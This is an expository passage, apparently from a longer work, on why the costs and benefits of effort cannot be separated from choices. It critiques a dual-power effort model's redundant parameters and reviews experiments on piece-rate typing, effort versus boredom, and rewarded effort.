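Like the net effort function, the model doesn't distinguish between liking exertion and liking what comes with it, such as better health, and Marcowski and colleagues didn't intend it to.

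### Different parameters with the same curve

The extra flexibility also creates a problem. Marcowski and colleagues do not make the following argument, but it relies only on their equation.

The weight w appears only in the products w·d₁ and (1 − w)·d₂. If two sets of parameters have the same products and the same exponents, they give the mug the same value at every number of stairs, so they predict the same choices. In the example, the products are 0.5 × 4 = 2 and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Setting w = 0.8, d₁ = 2.5 and d₂ = 7.5 gives the same products, 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 and 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5, and therefore the same curve.

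The first set of parameters describes someone who gives equal weight to the benefits and costs of effort. The second describes someone who gives the benefits four times as much weight as the costs but is far more sensitive to the costs. Both would make the same choices between a mug and cash, so those choices can't show which set is correct. Marcowski and colleagues allowed d₁ and d₂ to be as high as 100, so any w from 0.02 to 0.985 would reproduce the example perfectly.

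In general, for any w between 0 and 1, one can keep the products at a and b by setting

d₁ = a / w and d₂ = b / (1 − w)

More data would give better estimates of a and b but would never determine w. This model can describe people more accurately than a cost-only model, which gives a definite answer that may be wrong.

*The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* (Van Maanen and Miletić, 2020) describes the same problem in several widely used models of decision-making. Researchers usually fix one parameter at an arbitrary value so they can estimate the others, but their conclusions about individual parameters then depend on which one they fixed. In one simulation, Van Maanen and Miletić gave 20 artificial participants a trait that affected how much evidence each needed before reporting a signal. Under the standard constraint, the trait correlated strongly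 with that threshold, as it should. When they fixed the strength of the signal instead, the trait seemed to relate mainly to the amount of noise.

The same would happen with the mug. Suppose a, the benefit of the full climb, rises from 2 to 2.4 while b stays at 1.5. A researcher who fixes w at 0.5 will find that d₁ rises from 4 to 4.8 and nothing else changes. A researcher who fixes d₁ at 4 will find that w rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and d₂ from 3 to 3.75. The second researcher might report that people had become more sensitive to the costs of effort, although those costs have not changed.

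One of the paper's main results is that people give more weight to the benefits of past effort than to those of future effort. Marcowski and colleagues concluded this from their estimate that w was 0.11 higher for past effort. But a change in w can't be interpreted without knowing d₁ and d₂. If w rises from 0.5 to 0.61 and nothing else changes in the example, the value of the mug with 270 stairs rises from 22.5 to about 34 zloty. If d₁ also falls to 3.28 and d₂ rises to 3.85, the value stays the same.

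The difference in w may still reflect something real. A program that searches for the best fit can raise the benefit term by raising w, d₁ or both, so w may tend to be higher when the benefits are larger. How much of the change goes into w depends on where the search starts and how it proceeds. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the t-value of −66.76 that Marcowski and colleagues report, because the confidence interval for the difference, from −0.21 to −0.01, implies a t-value of about −2. Treating 1,000 random redraws of the same data as 1,000 separate observations would produce roughly the reported value.

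The slopes don't depend on w, so they remain the best evidence in the study that past and future effort have different effects. The predictions are unaffected too, because they depend only on the curve. In one comparison, Marcowski and colleagues penalized each model for its number of parameters, and theirs still came first, even though its penalty counted a parameter that it didn't need.

### A recovery test that would miss the problem

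Marcowski and colleagues checked whether they could recover the parameters. They simulated choices using each participant's estimated parameters, fitted the model to those choices, and compared the new estimates with the originals. The average new and original estimates did not differ significantly for any of the five parameters (p = 0.893 for w). They concluded that the model accurately regenerates individual parameter estimates.

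A comparison of averages can't support that conclusion. Suppose three people have true weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the test recovers 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. The average is right even though every individual estimate is wrong. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) recommends plotting the recovered values against the true ones, which should be tightly correlated and show no bias. It also recommends checking whether the recovered parameters are correlated with each other when the true ones are not, since this suggests that errors in one parameter are offsetting errors in another. In the dual-power model, a w that is too high should come with a d₁ that is too low and a d₂ that is too high.

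Marcowski and colleagues also plotted the differences between the original and recovered values, and found that most fell within the "95% limits of agreement". But these limits are the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. Poor recovery makes the differences more spread out, which widens the limits, so most differences will fall inside them almost regardless of how accurate the recovery is.

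The averages could match even if the choices contained no information about w. In the prediction tests, the program took its starting values from earlier fits to the participants' data. If it did the same in the recovery test, it would have started with a similar spread of weights, and uninformative choices would not have changed their average much.

The simulated choices also closely resembled the real ones and reproduced the different effects of past and future effort. This is good evidence that the fitted curves describe behavior, but it is no evidence about w, since any of the equivalent sets of parameters would have produced the same simulated choices. Wilson and Collins add that even successful parameter recovery is a best case, because the simulated people follow the model and real people may not.

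Replacing w·d₁ with a and (1 − w)·d₂ with b would remove the redundant parameter:

sv(x) = x · [1 + a·E^g₁ − b·E^g₂]

This version makes the same predictions with four parameters instead of five, but its benefit and cost terms are still hard to separate. In the paper's example of a value that only falls, both exponents are 2, so the equation x(1 + 0.4E² − 1.6E²) simplifies to x(1 − 1.2E²). Someone who gets no benefit from effort and has a cost of 1.2E² would make the same choices. When the exponents differ, the data can separate the two terms, but only if the benefit and cost are power functions. Without that assumption, equal amounts of pleasure and strain could be added at each stair count without changing any choice. Even this simpler version has almost as many parameters for its curve as the experiment has stair counts, which leaves little room to test the curve's shape.

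### The same 15 zloty for everyone

Marcowski and colleagues set x, the mug's value, at 15 zloty for everyone rather than inferring it for each person, and used that value to estimate the effects of effort. If the value is wrong, the estimated effects of effort will be wrong too, which is the reverse of the cost-only observer's mistake.

Someone who would pay only 5 zloty for the mug and doesn't mind climbing stairs will accept any offer above 5 zloty, however many stairs the mug requires. With x fixed at 15, the 10 zloty difference has to be modeled as a cost of effort. A value of g₂ close to 0 can produce this result, because it makes the cost appear almost in full at the first stair and hardly grow after that. Her lack of interest in the mug then looks like a dislike of effort. A sixth block with no stairs would have shown what the mug was worth to her.

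Ownership causes a similar difficulty. Participants chose the mug 58% of the time when told they already owned it, and 36% of the time when told they still had to earn it. Marcowski and colleagues suggest that this may be the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once it belongs to them. The statistical analysis used to estimate the slopes accounts for this with a separate term for past and future effort, but the dual-power model has no such term. If owning the mug raises its value from 15 to 20 zloty regardless of how many stairs it took, the model counts the extra 5 zloty as a benefit of effort. Ownership may therefore explain some of the additional rising curves for past effort and some of the difference in w.

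Using a single mug also makes it impossible to tell whether people enjoy the effort or value the mug more because of it. The equation multiplies x by the effects of effort, which treats effort as changing the mug's value. But when x is always 15, adding 50% to that value is the same as adding 7.5 zloty for the pleasure of climbing. A second mug worth 30 zloty would distinguish the two explanations, as a fuller box of stickers would for the children on the spiral. The gain should double to 15 zloty if effort raises the mug's value, but stay at 7.5 if people enjoy the climb. The brain signal in Zheng and Tang's experiment tended to rise with effort only when the prize was large, which better fits the explanation that effort raises the prize's value.

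### Larger rewards that make the work look harder

Even with two mugs, this test would assume that a reward's value doesn't change how demanding the effort seems. In the treadmill experiments in *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more effortful actions*, people gave higher effort estimates for better-paid routes, which contradicts that assumption.

In the first experiment, 22 people who exercised regularly ran at various speeds and slopes, then practiced estimating from a short animation how much energy a route would take. In the main task, they saw a payment of between 1 cent and 5 euros, followed by a cartoon character running a two-minute route. They chose either to run that route for the money or to do an easy, flat run for no pay, and then estimated how much energy the route would take. Each payment appeared equally often with each level of energy actually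 required. Participants earned a bonus for accurate estimates, and after every 18 choices they had to carry out one picked at random.

The researchers had expected larger payments to make the routes seem easier. People often underestimate how long their projects will take, perhaps because they focus on the goal and neglect the steps towards it, and a more attractive goal should hold more of their attention. Instead, increasing the payment level by one standard deviation raised the estimated cost by 2.0 points, while increasing the real cost by one standard deviation raised it by 15 points. Across both experiments, the effect of payment was 2.4 points.

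The second experiment, with 24 new participants, compared three explanations:

- People may believe that better-paid work is usually harder, and so treat the payment as a clue. The researchers therefore began each trial with an animated slot machine that picked the route and the payment separately. The effect remained. It was also no stronger in people who believed that, in life, less effort brings less reward.
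- The payment may cause excitement that people mistake for a sign of coming effort. Music that participants rated as more arousing did not raise their estimates. If the cause were pleasant feeling, the threat of losing money should have lowered them, but larger losses raised them too.
- People may work out how much effort a reward would justify, and then partly confuse this with how much the route requires.

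The results best supported the third explanation. Models based on it fitted the estimates and choices better than models that simply added an effect of payment, with a probability above 0.99. The researchers tested two versions of this explanation, and the data didn't favor either. In one, people calculate the most energy they would be willing to spend for the reward. In the other, they calculate the best amount to spend when more effort seems to make success more likely.

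The evidence against the other explanations is less conclusive. With 24 people, only a correlation of about 0.4 or more between belief and bias would have been significant. Participants rated the music after the main task, so it may not have affected their arousal while estimating costs. The researchers describe the effect as small, but they had trained people to be accurate, and it could be larger when people know less about the work ahead.

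The bias seems to affect choices as well as estimates. Models in which people acted on their biased estimates did better than models in which they acted on the real cost, again with a probability above 0.99. But the data for this comparison were limited, because 10 of the 24 people in the second experiment accepted more than 95% of the harder runs.

For an observer, the consequence is that R and C are not separate quantities. As a simple version, suppose that each unit of goal value adds k units to the cost that a person expects. The person then acts on

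U = R − (C + kR) = (1 − k)R − C

An observer who uses the real cost C will infer (1 − k)R instead of R. With k = 0.1, a goal worth 10 appears to be worth 9. Observing more routes wouldn't help, because someone with an unbiased view of the cost and a goal worth 9 would make the same choices. The treadmill researchers could detect the bias only because they had asked people to estimate the cost and could calculate the real cost with a standard exercise science formula.

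They also suggest that the bias might run the other way when people know how much effort a goal takes but have only a vague idea of its worth. People might then overestimate the goal's value because it is obviously hard to reach. The mug fits this description, since participants knew the exact number of stairs but had little basis for judging what an unfamiliar mug was worth to them. Such a bias could explain why they valued the mug more after reading that they had climbed further. It should also raise the mug's value when the stairs are still to come, but the cost of the climb would work against it there, and participants valued the mug less as the number of stairs increased.

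## Typing for different piece rates

The mug study varied the amount of work and kept the reward the same. *What Motivates Effort?* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) instead gave thousands of people the same dull task and randomly assigned how much each would earn for it. The results show how the net cost of effort rises as people work harder, but no amount of such data can separate the strain from the pleasure that offsets it.

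### Ten minutes of typing

In May 2015, 9,861 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, pressed the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes. Each pair of presses scored a point. Everyone received a flat $1. Only one paragraph of the instructions varied, and about 550 people saw each of its 18 versions. Five of the versions differed only in the piece rate, the bonus for points scored.

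| Bonus | Participants | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 540 | 1,521 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 538 | 1,883 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 558 | 2,029 |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 562 | 2,132 |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 566 | 2,175 |

People who earned nothing for their points still scored 70% as many points as the best-paid group. A tiny bonus raised the average a lot, and much larger bonuses added little more. Some of the increase came from people who would otherwise have barely tried. In the group with no piece rate, 20% scored below 1,000, compared with less than 8% in each group that had one.

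### Working back from pay to cost

In DellaVigna and Pope's model, a worker chooses the number of points e that maximizes

(s + p)e − c(e)

Here p is the pay per point, s is an intrinsic reward per point, and c(e) is the cost of effort. The worker types until the effort cost of the next point equals its total reward, so c′(e) = s + p.

A numerical example shows how to infer k and s from effort at two pay rates. Let c(e) = k·e²/2, so that the marginal cost of effort is k·e and the worker chooses e = (s + p)/k. Suppose workers do 10 units at zero pay and 15 units at a pay of 5 per unit. Raising pay by 5 raised effort by 5 units, so k is 1. Since workers do 10 units at zero pay, s is 10.

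This works only if workers in the two groups have the same s on average. People usually choose their own jobs, so the averages often differ. An unpaid job might attract people with an s of 10, while a job that pays 5 attracts people with an s of 4. The volunteers would do 10 units and the paid workers 9, and an observer might conclude that pay reduces effort. DellaVigna and Pope avoided this problem by assigning pay at random. A few people dropped out after seeing their pay, at slightly different rates in different groups, but too few to change the averages much.

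The cost of fast typing rises far more steeply than in the simple version, so they used

c(e) = k·e^(1+g)/(1+g)

where g sets the curvature, and g = 1 gives the simple version. Their estimate of g was 33. At that value, a worker who types 1% faster finds the next point about 39% more costly.

They estimated k, g and s from three groups, which received no bonus, 1 cent per 100 points and 10 cents per 100 points. Three averages determine three unknowns exactly, so the perfect fit to those groups is no evidence for the model. They tested the model on the 4-cent group, which they had left out of the estimation. The model predicted 2,116 points, and the group averaged 2,132, with a standard error of 26. A straight line between the 1-cent and 10-cent groups would have given 2,078. The average forecast of 208 academic experts, who had seen the same three averages, was 2,057.

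The group that earned 1 cent per 1,000 points was a harder test of the model. Some earlier experiments had found that very low pay discourages people, perhaps because they find it insulting, and the experts' average forecast was only 1,657 points. The model, which assumes that pay leaves s unchanged, predicted 1,893, and the group averaged 1,883. So the bonus doesn't seem to have reduced the intrinsic reward during those ten minutes, though pay could change people's tastes later.

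The estimate of s is much less certain than these predictions. Raising the bonus from 0.1 cents to 1 cent per 100 points added 146 points to the average, and raising it from 1 cent to 10 added another 146. If every tenfold cut in the reward lowers the average by 146 points, going from 2,029 points to 1,521 takes about three and a half such cuts. That puts s at about 0.0003 cents per 100 points, which is the estimate from a second cost function that DellaVigna and Pope tried. Their main cost function gives 0.00007 cents, or about a thousandth of a cent for the whole ten minutes. The two estimates of s differ almost fivefold, but the two functions' predictions for the 4-cent group differ by only one point.

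### The same choices with more pleasure and more pain

The predictions agree so well because they don't depend on the true size of s. Suppose that every unit of effort is more enjoyable than the model assumes, by some amount a, and also more tiring by the same amount. The worker's utility becomes

(s + a + p)e − [c(e) + a·e] = (s + p)e − c(e)

The two additions cancel at every level of effort and every rate of pay, so the worker behaves as before. The simple version gave an s of 10 only because it assumed the first unit of effort costs almost nothing. If that unit costs 4, s is 14.

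Choices at different rates of pay therefore reveal the net effort function, N(e) = c(e) − s·e, but not c(e) and s·e separately. The worker stops where the slope of N equals the piece rate, p, so each rate gives the slope at one level of effort. For the typists, the net cost of another 100 points was 0 cents at 1,521 points, 0.1 cents at 1,883, 1 cent at 2,029, 4 cents at 2,132 and 10 cents at 2,175. Calculating these figures requires assuming that all typists are alike, but not assuming a particular shape for the cost function.

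The piece-rate results also give no information about effort below 1,521 points. In the simple version, N(e) is e²/2 − 10e, which falls until 10 units and then rises, so a bonus can only push people above 10 units. A researcher would have to charge people for working to observe the falling part directly. At a charge of 4 per unit, the worker in the simple version would do 6 units.

Two workers with the same N can respond differently to a change that affects only one part of it:

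| | Enjoyment of 10 per unit, strain of e²/2 | Enjoyment of 14 per unit, strain of 4e + e²/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort at zero pay | 10 | 10 |
| Effort at a pay of 8 | 18 | 18 |
| Total enjoyment at zero pay | 100 | 140 |
| Total strain at zero pay | 50 | 90 |
| Effort at zero pay if a better keyboard halves the strain | 20 | 24 |
| Effort at zero pay if a duller screen halves the enjoyment | 5 | 3 |

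An employer can predict how much people will type at a new piece rate without knowing the split between strain and enjoyment. The same goes for predicting effort on a similar task, if its strain and pleasures are also similar. But an employer choosing between a better keyboard and a livelier screen needs to know the split. Effort with the new keyboard would be 20 + a, so measuring it could reveal the split, but only if the employer knew from another source that the keyboard halved the strain and left the enjoyment unchanged.

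Both workers in the table have a utility of 50 at zero pay, so the split affects how someone judges their welfare only if that person gives pain and pleasure different weights, as a doctor worried about injured wrists might.

The kind of reward that s represents can matter far more. Suppose the worker gets no pleasure from typing but feels guilty about doing less than 20 units, and each missing unit feels as bad as losing 10. Utility at zero pay is then −10(20 − e) − e²/2. The worker still does 10 units unpaid and 15 at a piece rate of 5, but utility when unpaid is −150 instead of +50. This worker would have been better off if nobody had asked for the typing. The guilt adds a loss of 200 that doesn't depend on effort, so the worker's response to a piece rate can't reveal it.

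### Mistaking enjoyment for a hidden reward

Suppose an observer knows that k is 1 but assumes that s is zero, as in a cost-only model. She sees the worker do 10 units for no pay. Another unit would cost the worker about 10, so she concludes that each finished unit must be worth 10 to the worker for some reason she can't see. She therefore values the worker's output at 100, even though it is worth nothing if the worker simply likes typing.

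Data on more piece rates wouldn't reveal her mistake, because a hidden reward of 10 from the product has the same effect on effort as enjoyment of 10 from the work. An offer of the goal without the effort would reveal it, as with the hiker's cable car. She would expect the worker to buy finished units at any price below 10, but the worker wouldn't pay anything. Assuming that s is zero is a choice of anchor, like the IRL learner's assumption that rest is worth 0.

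Two of DellaVigna and Pope's other groups show how this could happen with real people. For every 100 points participants scored, the Red Cross received 1 cent in the first group and 10 cents in the second. If people had worked for the donation, the second group should have worked much harder, but the groups averaged 1,907 and 1,918 points. According to the fitted model, typing for charity was worth about 0.13 cents per 100 points to the first group and 0.16 cents to the second. An observer who attributed all of this value to the donation would infer that a cent for the Red Cross was worth 0.13 cents to the first group and 0.016 cents to the second, although people had been assigned to the groups at random.

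DellaVigna and Pope attribute the result to warm glow, a good feeling from helping that doesn't depend on how much the help achieves. Like enjoyment of effort, warm glow comes from the act itself, so people's effort is a poor measure of how much they valued the money the Red Cross received.

### Why people type for nothing

DellaVigna and Pope suggest that s could include a sense of duty, gratitude for the flat $1, competitiveness, or pleasure in the task as a kind of game. Participants may also have feared that the researchers would reject poor work, despite their promise to approve any score. In that case, the observer who inferred a hidden reward would be partly right, because the typing would have protected the $1.

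In another group, an unexpected gift of 40 cents raised unpaid effort only from 1,521 to 1,602 points, so gratitude for money is probably a small part of s. A request to "please try as hard as you can" raised the average more, to 1,740, and telling people that many others had scored more than 2,000 raised it to 1,848. The keys were no more pleasant to press in these groups, which suggests that s depends a good deal on what people think is expected of them.

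De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, directly tested participants' wish to please researchers. They used the same typing task and told some participants, "You will do us a favor if you work more than you normally would," while asking others to work less.

| Bonus | Asked to work less | No request | Asked to work more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 1,020 | about 1,360 | about 1,620 |
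| 1 cent per 100 points | about 1,800 | about 1,900 | about 1,970 |

The requests moved unpaid effort by about 600 points and paid effort by about 170. When the researchers only said that they expected more or less work, without asking for a favor, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

De Quidt and colleagues added the wish to please to DellaVigna and Pope's model and estimated that it was worth 0.2 to 0.3 cents per 100 points. People clearly will work for the researchers' sake if asked. But the estimates gave no evidence that people who weren't asked had guessed that the researchers wanted more effort. If anything, these people seemed to guess that the researchers wanted less, though these estimates were noisy. The experiment doesn't rule out simple obedience, because the standard instructions already told everyone to type as quickly as possible.

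In the expanded model, an unpaid worker who takes a request to work less at face value has an effective reward of s minus at least 0.2 cents per 100 points. These workers still scored about 1,020 points, so s must be more than 0.2 cents per 100 points, which is over 2,000 times DellaVigna and Pope's main estimate for the same task. The participants were different, but a difference in how much they like typing probably doesn't explain such a large gap. A more likely explanation is that estimates of s are unreliable when they depend on extending a cost curve far beyond the rewards people actually faced.

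Another way to reduce participants' wish to please is to hide the experiment from them. DellaVigna and Pope (2019), in *Stability of Experimental Results*, asked people to copy occupations from Second World War conscription cards. After 40 required cards, participants could do up to 20 more, under versions of the same incentives. One group had signed a consent form, while another saw what looked like an ordinary job. The ranking of 15 incentives by effort was similar in both groups, with a correlation of 0.84, compared with the 0.88 expected if the groups differed only by chance. Awareness of the experiment therefore had little effect on which incentives worked best. It could still have raised effort equally under all of them, because that would not change the ranking.

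### Effort or nothing to do

People may type because the alternative is to sit and watch a clock. *Do Humans Prefer Cognitive Effort Over Doing Nothing?* (Wu, Ferguson and Inzlicht, 2023) reports 12 studies in which people repeatedly chose between two decks of cards on a screen. One deck led to a mental task and the other to about ten seconds of doing nothing. In the "add-3" task, people saw four digits one at a time and typed each digit plus 3, so that 1729 became 4052. In the Stroop task, they named the color in which a word such as "red" appeared. Neither deck paid extra.

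| Effortful option | Alternative | Participants in each study | Share of choices for effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 to each digit | Do nothing | 63; 63 | 60%; 58% |
| Add 1 to each digit | Do nothing | 123; 62; 146 | 50%; 49%; 46% |
| Add 1, 2, 3 or 4, varying by trial | Do nothing | 105 | 55% |
| Stroop task, online | Do nothing | 83 | 54% |
| Stroop task, in a laboratory | Do nothing | 39 | 40% |
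| Stroop task | Watch the computer do it | 124; 90 | 63%; 67% |
| Count two kinds of picture | Look at the same pictures | 166; 161 | 59%; 51% |

Across all 12 studies, people chose effort slightly more than half the time. The average effect was 0.21 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.41, and it disappeared under some other rules for excluding participants. Wu and colleagues recruited 2,311 people, including 49 for a pilot study, and kept 1,274, so the choice of rules matters. The safer conclusion is that people didn't generally avoid effort when the alternative was to do nothing.

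Wanting to please the researchers doesn't seem to explain why people chose effort. In the two picture-counting studies, Wu and colleagues randomly assigned people to higher or lower pay for taking part, and those with higher pay were no more likely to choose effort. People who tended to give socially desirable answers weren't significantly more likely to choose it either. Needing something to look at can't be the whole explanation, because people preferred doing the Stroop task to watching the computer do it.

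Dislike of idleness fits better. In 11 of the 12 studies, people rated doing nothing as significantly more boring than the task, though they rated the task as more demanding. Wu and colleagues conclude that boredom and effort are both costs, and that boredom can be at least as costly as effort. An observer who assumes idleness is worth 0 would mistake relief from boredom for a hidden reward from solving sums, as the IRL learner did with the hiker's boring days at home.

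If relief from boredom is part of s, s depends on what else people could be doing. The typists worked at home and could have looked at their phones instead. About a third of the people Wu and colleagues recruited admitted to doing something else during the study. Boredom is therefore a weaker explanation for unpaid typing at home than it would be in a bare laboratory room.

Even a model that gives each option its own fixed value doesn't fit these results well. In the pilot study, people choosing between adding 3 and adding 1 picked the harder task only 39% of the time. Other participants chose adding 3 over doing nothing about 59% of the time. In a softmax model with the same β throughout, those two figures imply that people should choose adding 1 over doing nothing about 70% of the time, but they did so between 46% and 50% of the time. The comparisons involve different people, and the pilot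 was small, but an easy task may lose much of its appeal when there is nothing harder to compare it with. Wu and colleagues suggest that adding 1 may be so simple that it is close to doing nothing.

The value of effort also changed as the studies went on. Each additional trial lowered the odds of choosing effort by about 1%. In the laboratory study, people chose the Stroop task on half of the first 25 trials and 40% of all 100, which means they chose it on about 35% of the last 60. An observer who saw only the first 25 trials would conclude that people find the Stroop task no worse than doing nothing, but the last 60 alone would suggest that they prefer doing nothing.

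## Paying people to choose harder tasks

In Wu and colleagues' studies, people became less willing within a single session to choose effort. Rewards may change the value of effort for much longer. If they do, a net effort function that an observer estimates once will go out of date. Wolff (2024), in *On the specifics of valuing effort*, notes that people differ stably in how much they value effort, and participants in the mug study also differed in how stairs affected the mug's value. But stable differences can still come from experience. Someone whose employer rewarded hard work for ten years may value effort more than someone whose employer never noticed it.

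### How effort could become rewarding

A signal that regularly comes before a reward can become rewarding itself, which psychologists call secondary reward. *Learned Industriousness* (Eisenberger, 1992) proposed that the feeling of working hard can be such a signal. Repeatedly rewarding hard work makes that feeling less unpleasant, while rewarding easy work raises the value of low effort and lowers the value of high effort.

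Eisenberger objected that the utility models of the time treated the unpleasantness of effort as fixed. He thought adjusting that unpleasantness for a single task would not correct the models, because rewarding people for effort on one task changes how they approach many others.

In one of his experiments, second- and third-grade children chose repeatedly between copying nonsense words for a larger payment and waiting for a smaller one. Over the next several days, one group earned money for high performance in counting, picture memory and shape matching, a second earned money for low performance, and a third did none of these tasks. When the children chose again between copying and waiting, only the high-performance group picked copying more often than before. An observer who assumed that effort was a fixed cost would conclude that these children had come to care more about money.

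An experiment Mirsky published in 1975 counts against the alternative that effort makes the reward itself more attractive, at least in rats. Hungry rats preferred a level alley to a sloping one, so the slope deterred them. After finding food at the end of both alleys, they showed no preference for the box that had been at the end of the sloping one.

In many of these experiments, the later task also brought a reward. The children still earned money for copying, so they had good reason to expect that effort would be rewarded. Some tests with rats removed the food, but a rat that has learned to run fifteen times for one meal may keep trying for a while after the food stops. We would have better evidence that effort itself has become valuable if people chose it when they knew it wouldn't be rewarded.

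### Paid memory tests and unpaid sums

*Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (Clay, Mlynski and colleagues, 2022) looked for such evidence in a laboratory experiment with 121 students. The students did 15 blocks of the N-back memory test at three levels of difficulty. After each block they saw how much they had won, but they didn't know what determined the amount.

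In the experimental group, the easiest blocks paid 1 to 5 cents, the middle ones 10 to 15 and the hardest 40 to 60. The exact amount within each range depended on effort, measured as the time between the electrical signal that starts a heartbeat and the moment blood leaves the heart. This time gets shorter as people try harder. In the control group, a computer picked payments from the same ranges at random.

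The students then solved 50 addition problems and chose how hard these would be. At level 1 they added numbers between 1 and 3, and at level 5 numbers between 7 and 35. The researchers told the students they would get no money or feedback. The experimental group chose an average level of 3.10, compared with 2.87 in the control group.

Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment five times online with 1,457 people. They couldn't measure heartbeats online, so the experimental group's payments depended only on the difficulty of each block.

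| Experiment | Participants | Increase in chosen difficulty (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 121 | 0.34 | 0.029 |
| Online, first | 228 | 0.23 | 0.083 |
| Online, second | 255 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Online, third | 241 | 0.29 | 0.026 |
| Online, fourth | 233 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Online, fifth | 500 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| All five online | 1,457 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The laboratory figure of 0.34 is calculated from the two groups' averages. The p-values are adjusted for how good people thought they were at math; without this adjustment, the laboratory result has a p-value of 0.055.

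Two of the five online results are significant, which is normal for a small effect. If the true difference is 0.22 standard deviations, an experiment with 240 people will reach significance about 40% of the time. The combined estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.33, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the training accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the difficulty people chose.

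It is less clear what the training rewarded, because difficulty determined most of the payment even in the laboratory. A student whose cardiac measurements showed little effort on one of the hardest blocks still earned 40 cents, while a student who tried very hard on a block of medium difficulty earned at most 15. Clay and colleagues acknowledge that people may have learned to associate money with demanding tasks rather than with effort.

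The control group also makes the result harder to interpret. Its members were paid at random, so they learned that hard blocks paid no better than easy ones, and Eisenberger discusses evidence that rewards unrelated to what one does can reduce later effort. Unlike the children's experiment, Clay and colleagues' experiments had no untrained group, so we can't tell from their results whether effort-based pay raised the value of effort or random pay lowered it.

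One rule for excluding online participants may also have exaggerated the difference. To remove people who weren't trying, Clay and colleagues left out anyone who won less than 200 cents. Blocks with less than 50% accuracy paid nothing. If the payments were the same as in the laboratory, someone in the experimental group who failed three of the five hardest blocks would have won about 178 cents, too little to stay in the analysis. Someone in the control group with the same failures would have won about 262 cents on average. The rule could therefore have removed more people who struggled with hard tasks from the experimental group than from the control group. The bias is probably small, because participants passed more than 93% of blocks.

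### Weaker results from other designs

Lin, Westbrook, Fan and Inzlicht (2024) separated reward for choosing hard tasks from reward for performing well. They found limited evidence that rewarding effort made people more willing to choose harder tasks after the rewards stopped, and mixed evidence that it did so in an unrelated task that never offered rewards. Brooker and Lo Iacono (2025), in *A Comment on "An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort"*, reproduced these results from the original data and found that they held under different statistical assumptions. Their reanalysis makes a mistake in the original analysis less likely, but it didn't test new participants.

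The disagreement with Clay and colleagues may come partly from the choice of control group, since theirs received pay unrelated to effort. People paid for performing well may also learn that effort is rewarded, which would make them more like people paid for effort. But this depends on the task. In Clay and colleagues' laboratory experiment, accuracy fell as the blocks got harder, so paying for accuracy would have favored the easy blocks.

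Paying someone to choose a hard task also rewards the decision, whether or not the person then tries, but in Eisenberger's theory the reward has to follow the feeling of effort. Pay can also reduce people's interest in the activity that earned it, which is why Clay and colleagues tested people on a different task. Reduced interest could explain why people's willingness to choose harder tasks didn't clearly persist in Lin and colleagues' experiment, but not why the evidence from the unrelated task was mixed.

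*Investigating the Effect of Rewarding Effort on Delayed Gratification* (Oberhollenzer, 2026), a master's thesis, compared effort-based pay with performance-based pay among 146 psychology students. The heart measure showed no reliable difference in effort between the groups during the unpaid math task (p = 0.37). This doesn't contradict Clay and colleagues, who found that their groups chose different levels of difficulty but also found no difference on that measure between people working at the same level. A study of 146 people would detect a difference of 0.22 standard deviations only about a quarter of the time.

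*The pleasure of effort*, from the same research group as Clay and colleagues, used a better control. Each person in the control group received the same payments as someone in the experimental group, but in random order. The researchers then assigned the difficulty of the unpaid sums, so the experiment didn't test whether people would choose harder ones. The groups did not differ in how much they said they wanted to do the sums or liked doing them, although their smiling muscles responded differently.

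Practicing effort without a reward may not be enough to make people value it more. *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value* (2026) found no reliable change in how much students valued physical effort, or in how much effort they made in another task. The researchers suggest that the value of physical effort may be relatively stable. But the study tested regular exposure to hard exercise, while Eisenberger's theory concerns effort that leads to a reward.

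### Two people with the same goals

If rewards do change the value of effort, an observer can mistake a difference in experience for a difference in goals. Suppose Ana and Ben each choose between a hard sum and an easy one. For both, solving the hard sum is worth 3 units more but takes 4 units more strain. Ben doesn't enjoy effort, because his past rewards never depended on it. The hard sum is therefore 1 unit worse for him, and in the softmax model with β = 1 he chooses it 27% of the time. Ana's past rewards have made the extra effort enjoyable, which adds 2 units to the hard sum's value. That makes it 1 unit better than the easy one, so she chooses it 73% of the time.

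A cost-only observer who knows about the strain will correctly infer that Ben values solving the hard sum 3 units more than solving the easy one, but she will infer a difference of 5 units for Ana. If someone offered to sell Ana and Ben the finished answers, the observer would expect Ana to pay up to 5 units extra for the answer to the hard sum. Ana would pay no more than 3 units extra, the same as Ben.

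The training in Clay and colleagues' online experiments had a much smaller effect of 0.22 standard deviations, or about 0.4 in log-odds by a standard conversion. That would raise Ben's rate from 27% to about 35%, and the observer would overestimate his goal value by 0.4 units. Years of rewarded effort might have a larger effect, but we can't tell how much larger from a training phase of about 15 minutes.

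Differences in past rewards don't bias the piece-rate comparisons, because DellaVigna and Pope assigned pay at random.

### An effort term that learns

To allow for experience, a model needs an effort term for each person that changes with past rewards. Let v be the extra enjoyment that someone gets from the effort of a hard task compared with an easy one. In the example, the extra net effort of the hard sum is then 4 − v. A simple rule updates v after each hard task:

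v(new) = v(old) + α·(d − v(old))

Here d is how much more the task paid than an easy one would have, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the person learns. If α is 0.2 and hard tasks pay 2 units more, v rises from 0 to about 1.3 after five hard tasks and then approaches 2. If payments are random, d averages 0 and v stays near 0.

An observer can't separate v from Ana's goal value using only her current choices. A record of her past tasks and payments would help, especially if it included choices from before and after the rewards. If Ana went from choosing the hard sum 27% of the time to choosing it 73% of the time, the observer could infer that something had changed by 2 units. To attribute the change to v, the observer would still have to assume that Ana's goal value and strain had stayed the same.

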